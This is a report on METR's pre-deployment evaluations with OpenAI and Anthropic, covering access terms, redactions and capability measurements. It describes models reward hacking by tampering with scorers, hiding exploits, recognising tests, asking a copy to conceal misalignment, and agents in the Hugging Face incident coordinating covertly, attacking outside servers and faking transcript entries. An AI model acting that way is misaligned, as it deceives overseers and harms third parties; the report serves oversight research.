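# METR's pre-deployment partnerships with AI companies and government safety institutes

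## METR and its first access to unreleased models, 2023 to April 2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California. It tests the most advanced AI models to learn what they can do on a computer without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It was previously part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), under the name ARC Evals. Going by the dates in METR's *Updates*, it announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took its present name on 4 December 2023.

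Much of METR's work with companies has been pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. METR describes a possible future in which AI systems broadly more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and events move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. A warning would have to come before then, which is the case for testing early. But before release only the developer has the model, so it sets the terms for outside testers, including how many days they get, which version they test, how much background information they receive, and what they may publish afterwards. Much of METR's history with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, concerns these terms.

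Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A small share of METR's funding comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

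METR takes no money from AI companies and declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It accepts access to models and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text companies use to measure model usage. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they are a benefit in kind. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in each assessment of a company.

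### The GPT-4 and Claude pilot

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. Most of them did red teaming, looking for flaws as an attacker would, in fields such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity. ARC Evals instead examined whether the model could copy itself to a new machine, acquire money and computing power, and keep running without human help.

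A language model by itself only produces text. To test what early versions of GPT-4 could do with a computer, ARC Evals connected them to a scaffold, a program that sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model picks an action, the program returns the result, and the cycle repeats. A human watched and could step in. ARC Evals found these versions ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown on their own.

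That finding applied to several early versions of GPT-4, not the one released to the public. ARC Evals had no access to the final model and could not fine-tune any version (train it further on examples of a particular task). OpenAI acknowledged both gaps in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model, in a passage that METR later quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The earlier versions had fallen short partly because they were weaker at solving problems and could take in less text at once than the released model. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" of its risky abilities. OpenAI called this a next step, so by its own account it launched GPT-4 without a reliable outside judgment of those abilities.

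ARC Evals ran a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude in the same period. It did the work for both companies under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

### The 2024 exchange over METR's role

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed the safety practices of AI companies, argued that METR did not have standing access to new models before release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed. METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Stein-Perlman knew of only one recent case of a developer giving any evaluator early access, Google DeepMind's sharing with UK AISI, which looked minimal. A later correction added that outside groups had tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and could turn off its safety filters.

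Stein-Perlman argued that outside evaluation improves a company's own understanding of the risk and, if the evaluator may publish, helps the public hold the company to account. For either purpose, the evaluator needs deeper access than a customer gets. In Stein-Perlman's view, red teaming was no substitute, because a red teamer might spend ten hours improvising against a model, while an evaluation team uses test suites that took something like 10,000 hours to build.

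The companies' objections were mostly practical. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support" from its staff. An employee at one developer reportedly thought outside evaluators were slow, and worse than the company at drawing out what its models could do. A commenter who appears to have taken part in the METR work said it was hard for Anthropic because the company was overhauling its deployment systems just when METR needed the model to stay online, and because both organisations were growing so fast that the contact people kept changing. If that is right, the difficulty came largely from bad timing, and later rounds should have been easier.

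In its own post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR conceded more than Stein-Perlman had claimed. Stein-Perlman had counted the GPT-4 and Claude evaluations as real, but METR called them "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, and said they provided no meaningful oversight. Under the NDA, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, nobody had formally expected the results to inform a release decision, and METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

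METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluation, meaning test procedures that a government, a company's internal team or another outside group could run, and that it did not need to be an auditor itself. It was talking to companies about becoming a third-party evaluator with formal access commitments, but had no such arrangement yet. Whether it would expand into that role depended partly on whether governments made access compulsory and whether companies were keen.

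### From GPT-4o to o3

The dated list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* supports Stein-Perlman's claim. It has no entries between the one for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024. From then until April 2025, consecutive entries are at most about three months apart. METR marks all the entries on OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships and accepts no compensation for the work.

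METR's partnerships did not always give it early access to models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI brought METR in only after releasing the text version of GPT-4o. METR ran a simple agent on long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its performance with that of humans working under different time limits. It found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. OpenAI reported 86 tasks in 31 families, while METR reported 77 in 30.

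METR again had access before launch to OpenAI's o1 models, which were released on 12 September 2024. These models write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, two weeks after it first received a model from the family and six days after it received o1-preview itself.

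This was short compared with the time METR suggested in its published guidance from the same year. In its *Resources* for evaluators, METR estimated that an experienced small team with a working set-up could hopefully do adequate elicitation within a month. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by adjusting the scaffold, finding out why attempts fail, and fixing the failures that are easy to fix.

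The o1-preview results show why the missing weeks mattered. With a basic scaffold, the model used tools poorly and scored below public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose from several options at each step, o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. It also made non-trivial progress on two of seven tasks that imitate hard parts of AI research, although slow API connections made comparisons on these tasks less clear. METR judged that only a small share of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It reported that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model, but cautioned that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

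That caveat makes a low score on a safety test much less reassuring. A low score after six days shows the least the model can do, but a decision about release depends on the most it can do. Evaluators can estimate that maximum better if they have some advantage over later users, such as a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune. ARC Evals had no fine-tuning access in 2023, and METR's remarks on o1-preview suggest that this limitation still mattered. METR thought that small amounts of fine-tuning, or more computation while the model worked, would raise the scores.

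METR's reports on two Anthropic models came out months after the models' release. It published its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 October 2024. For the upgraded version of October 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned an independent assessment by METR, which METR described as pre-deployment in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*. METR promised its report soon and published one on 31 January 2025, about three months after the upgraded model's release, together with its results for the full o1 model.

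By this time METR was changing how it scored models. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) described the aim as a number that rises as models become more dangerous, and whose absolute value a developer can use to tell when it needs safeguards. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), also from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which partly meets this aim. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of computer tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model fails at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model works on them. The horizon measures ability, but it is not enough by itself to determine how dangerous a model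 with a given horizon is.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, had a horizon of about 30 minutes. METR had seven days to test it and an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training. The *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) called METR's tests "quick experiments" and noted that METR ran them in a scaffold built for o1. This time, OpenAI also shared a subset of its internal test results, along with context to help METR interpret them. In METR's own tests, GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1, as OpenAI's results had predicted. METR's conclusion was therefore better supported than it would have been by a week of testing alone, although OpenAI had chosen which results to share. METR thought that checking a developer's internal results was a promising direction for outside evaluation.

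Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher, at roughly 50 minutes. METR published its report on that model on 4 April 2025, again after the release.

METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, lasted 15 days, longer than any earlier evaluation in the OpenAI series. OpenAI again supplied a subset of its internal results. It wrote in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that outside assessors as a group had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it mentioned only earlier checkpoints when describing METR's work. METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said that METR had retested Claude 3.7 on the updated tasks for comparison. Its estimated time horizon was 54 minutes. Another participant noted that o3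 seemed to have had a budget of 16 million tokens per task, compared with Claude's 2 million. The METR employee mostly doubted that a larger budget would have helped Claude, but acknowledged that the old limit might be out of date.

METR also found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts. It got high scores in ways the tasks' designers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The rate varied widely by task. In one task, where the agent must make a piece of graphics-processor code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by rewriting the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. METR scored every successful hack as zero.

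A model that games its tests to raise its score might also deliberately underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but the outputs would not necessarily reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

The website Briefly, summarising a TechCrunch story about the short testing time, quotes METR as saying it did its testing "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* relays an earlier, broader allegation by the Financial Times that some testers had less than a week for safety checks on a major upcoming release. OpenAI denied that it was compromising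 on safety.

METR's own record neither confirms nor refutes the newspaper's report. METR had two weeks to test OpenAI's o1 family, one week for GPT-4.5, and a little over two weeks for o3. The testing time did not shrink steadily, but all three periods were well short of the month in METR's guidance, and other testers may have had less time.

METR also had a more basic objection, which a longer testing window would not have resolved. In January 2025, it had published a piece arguing that models can be dangerous before any public release, so pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing risk. In discussing o3, it repeated that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". A developer can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before an evaluator sees the finished version. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both warned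 that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests on a fully trained model, and both suggested testing models during development as one remedy.

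## Wider access to models and company evidence, from GPT-5 on

In January 2025, METR argued that testing an AI model just before release comes too late to prevent some harms, because a company can endanger outsiders merely by having a powerful model. A thief could take its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended while working inside the company, or even during training, and might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR contrasted this with consumer products. Car makers crash-test cars and toy makers check for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Testing an AI model just before release makes sense for the same reason if the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

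METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but the stored weights are still worth stealing. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and disclose more about how they make these decisions. It still thought pre-release testing was probably necessary.

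This was awkward for METR because companies had mostly offered it pre-release testing. From August 2025, METR kept running these tests but also asked for more evidence from inside the companies and tried to draw conclusions about models that didn't exist yet.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks. According to OpenAI's system card, the company supplied all the key background information METR requested and let it read the model's chain of thought in some of the tests. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours.

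METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead them strategically about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or replicate and sustain itself outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold after another improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. The conclusions therefore cover some models that OpenAI might build and use internally before any outsider sees them, which partly addresses the objection METR raised in January.

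Access to GPT-5's chain of thought let METR look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a way it could not with o3. An automated monitor based on o4-mini reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. METR staff also read some of the reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task. METR thought that current models were far from able to fake the results undetected, but clean results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test.

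Reading the model's reasoning also helps only if training has not taught the model to hide things in it. METR can't verify this from outside the company, so it wrote an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI about them. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer says these answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

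The public saw only a summary of the answers. METR employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight. That may well be right, but readers cannot check it, and METR itself had to trust that OpenAI's answers were accurate.

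The wider access didn't solve the timing problem. METR noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would have been before it received the model.

METR used the same approach in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances and assumed they were true.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

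By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR's own tests could no longer support a conclusion without help from the company. METR listed what OpenAI had provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards
- access to the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had piloted for its Frontier Risk Report, a study of four companies

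METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its full reasoning, which appears to be more than it had for o3. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent set-up, which made the evaluation difficult. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

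METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Because the horizon comes from a fitted curve, a few long tasks can change it a lot. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task, though it might have solved it honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do and pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time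 work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its results also depended on detecting the cheating, and it believed that the wording of prompts and instructions could change how often a model cheats. The scoring rule had mattered much less seven months earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when counting the cheating runs as successes raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

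METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research and development (AI R&D). It also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR based these judgments mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

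METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was so visible. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This inference seems fairly weak, since monitoring would miss a model that was competently hiding something. METR itself noted that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

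METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could also publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that was by then public.

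The contract gave OpenAI more power than that understanding suggests. METR acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol depended partly on scores OpenAI had shared with it, so this right could have covered at least some of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also called the arrangement "an excellent step forward" and welcomed the chance to develop the methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

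### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had meanwhile begun to assess whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November described plans to regularly assess loss-of-control risk at each developer and combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR said the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired the idea.

The case for wider access goes beyond timing. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin pointed out that a model's abilities and inclinations are only part of what makes it dangerous inside a company. The model also needs an opportunity to cause harm, which depends on the company's security and on what it lets its AI agents do. Testing the model alone, however early, would not show whether it has that opportunity.

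METR ran its first exercise in February and March 2026 and published the Frontier Risk Report in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

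The central question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

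The "motive" was limited to completing assigned tasks. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task, according to the report, as quoted by 80,000 Hours. An agent seeking more computing power to complete its assignment could have a reason to start a rogue deployment. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power.

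The agents' abilities were also uneven. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, they completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which a rogue deployment would need in order to survive.

Some of the reassurance came from information that only the companies could supply. METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Together, this evidence made it likely that reading a model's chain of thought would reveal any plan to do harm. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside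 Anthropic could disable or fool its systems with modest effort.

METR told its donors that this depth of access had allowed it to put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats of its previous projects. It considered periodic company-wide assessments much more promising for risks from misalignment than studying one model at each launch. The findings seem to support this view, since a test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone could not have shown whether OpenAI would notice a rogue deployment. The public could still see much of the underlying evidence only if the companies approved its release.

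### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that some risk is low. It reads each report along with non-public material and publishes a critique. The first review, in autumn 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot Sabotage Risk Report. METR saw the unredacted text and agreed with the company's assessment.

Later reviews contained sharper disagreements. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought the company had relied too heavily on its alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether the model has harmful tendencies (METR, 2026). The model may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR reviewed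 two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second (METR, 2026).

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the clearest example of an outside reviewer finding weaknesses in a company's evidence. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its own staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, an error that matters more in a small survey like this one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It said Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up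 research substantially before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then other evidence was available, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. One limit of this review was that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

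The disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 report had higher stakes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) gives the details in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

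Readers could not tell from the public report how close the estimate was. METR knew because Anthropic had shared the private version with it as part of a larger assessment inside the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR described no comparable right for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

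### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's new models were still tested before release, and these tests increasingly had the same problem as the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were "getting harder to measure".

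METR made up for some of this with information from Anthropic. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied primarily on what the company told METR and on background knowledge of earlier models, with METR's own tests as supporting evidence. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI R&D (METR, 2026).

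METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, and ran it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to assess the model's alignment.

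Two weeks is no more time than METR had for o3 in 2025, and less than it had for GPT-5. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR also said that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model nonetheless drew on external testing when it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, saying that the testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is probably accurate, but findings can be consistent with a company's claim without being a check on it, and someone who read only the system card's summary could easily miss the difference.

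The summary of METR's next pre-release evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared with the model on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September. By November, METR had published an assessment based on much more internal information (METR, 2026). In an unusual notice, METR directed readers to that assessment for its broader view of how far Anthropic had automated AI research.

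## METR staff working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, METR staff spent more time on company premises, where they could question researchers and read internal records. This work began with six days at OpenAI after a serious incident. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to host METR teams.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each require an agent to use one specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

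On 28 July, METR published a post on how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August.

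They found that one agent had set up an unsanctioned message board in Artifactory, the system the agents used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

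An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which led agents given those tasks to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check the records of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never implemented a check of those records, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

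The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Some also learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. All the false entries METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

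METR's access improved during the investigation because it pointed out gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it added 1,196 transcripts found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its sender, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check provides much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant.

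The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data.

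The agreed scope left out several questions that bear on the risk: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR's review covered events only up to 13 July, though OpenAI reported that agents later compromised more of its own infrastructure. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes that account, in which OpenAI says that the activity leading up to the breach began in May and that it has since tightened its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

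OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR also wanted companies to keep inviting investigators in after serious incidents, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it means that a voluntary arrangement can soften a report even where the company redacts little.

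### The September pledges and METR's principles

In September, the month after METR's report on the incident, both companies promised outside assessors much deeper access. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment as part of this appeal. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in response on 12 September.

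Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant commitment as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's pledge, because a company could partner with an evaluator and still give it very little access.

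METR published its principles for working with AI companies on 14 October. They include the right to disclose whether a company has redacted material that matters to METR's findings, so readers at least know whether important evidence is missing. METR relied on this right when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. The principles let METR accept a company's right to withhold information, which makes agreements easier to reach but leaves the company in control of what the public sees.

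### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced the next day that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

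Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It said outside evaluators could see that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions, but needed expertise and independence, including no equity in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

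METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic could not veto publication, as 春夏冬 reported, but could require METR to redact certain sensitive information. This is an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. But even without a veto, a company may still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion, and METR's next major publication showed how much difference such redactions make.

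### The November assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark results, headcount, AI usage and the computing power used for training. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

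Anthropic announced the employee-like access only about nine weeks into this eleven-week period, so the assessment is at best a partial test of the new terms. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to run those models itself.

The dates when new models became available to most Anthropic staff were among the most useful records. With them, METR could place models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Outsiders who see only public launches cannot do this, and may not know that a stronger model is already helping to build its successor.

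Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is clear, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

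| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider partly because a combined index requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and a different assumption changes how large each improvement looks. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold acceleration.

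METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later progress. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

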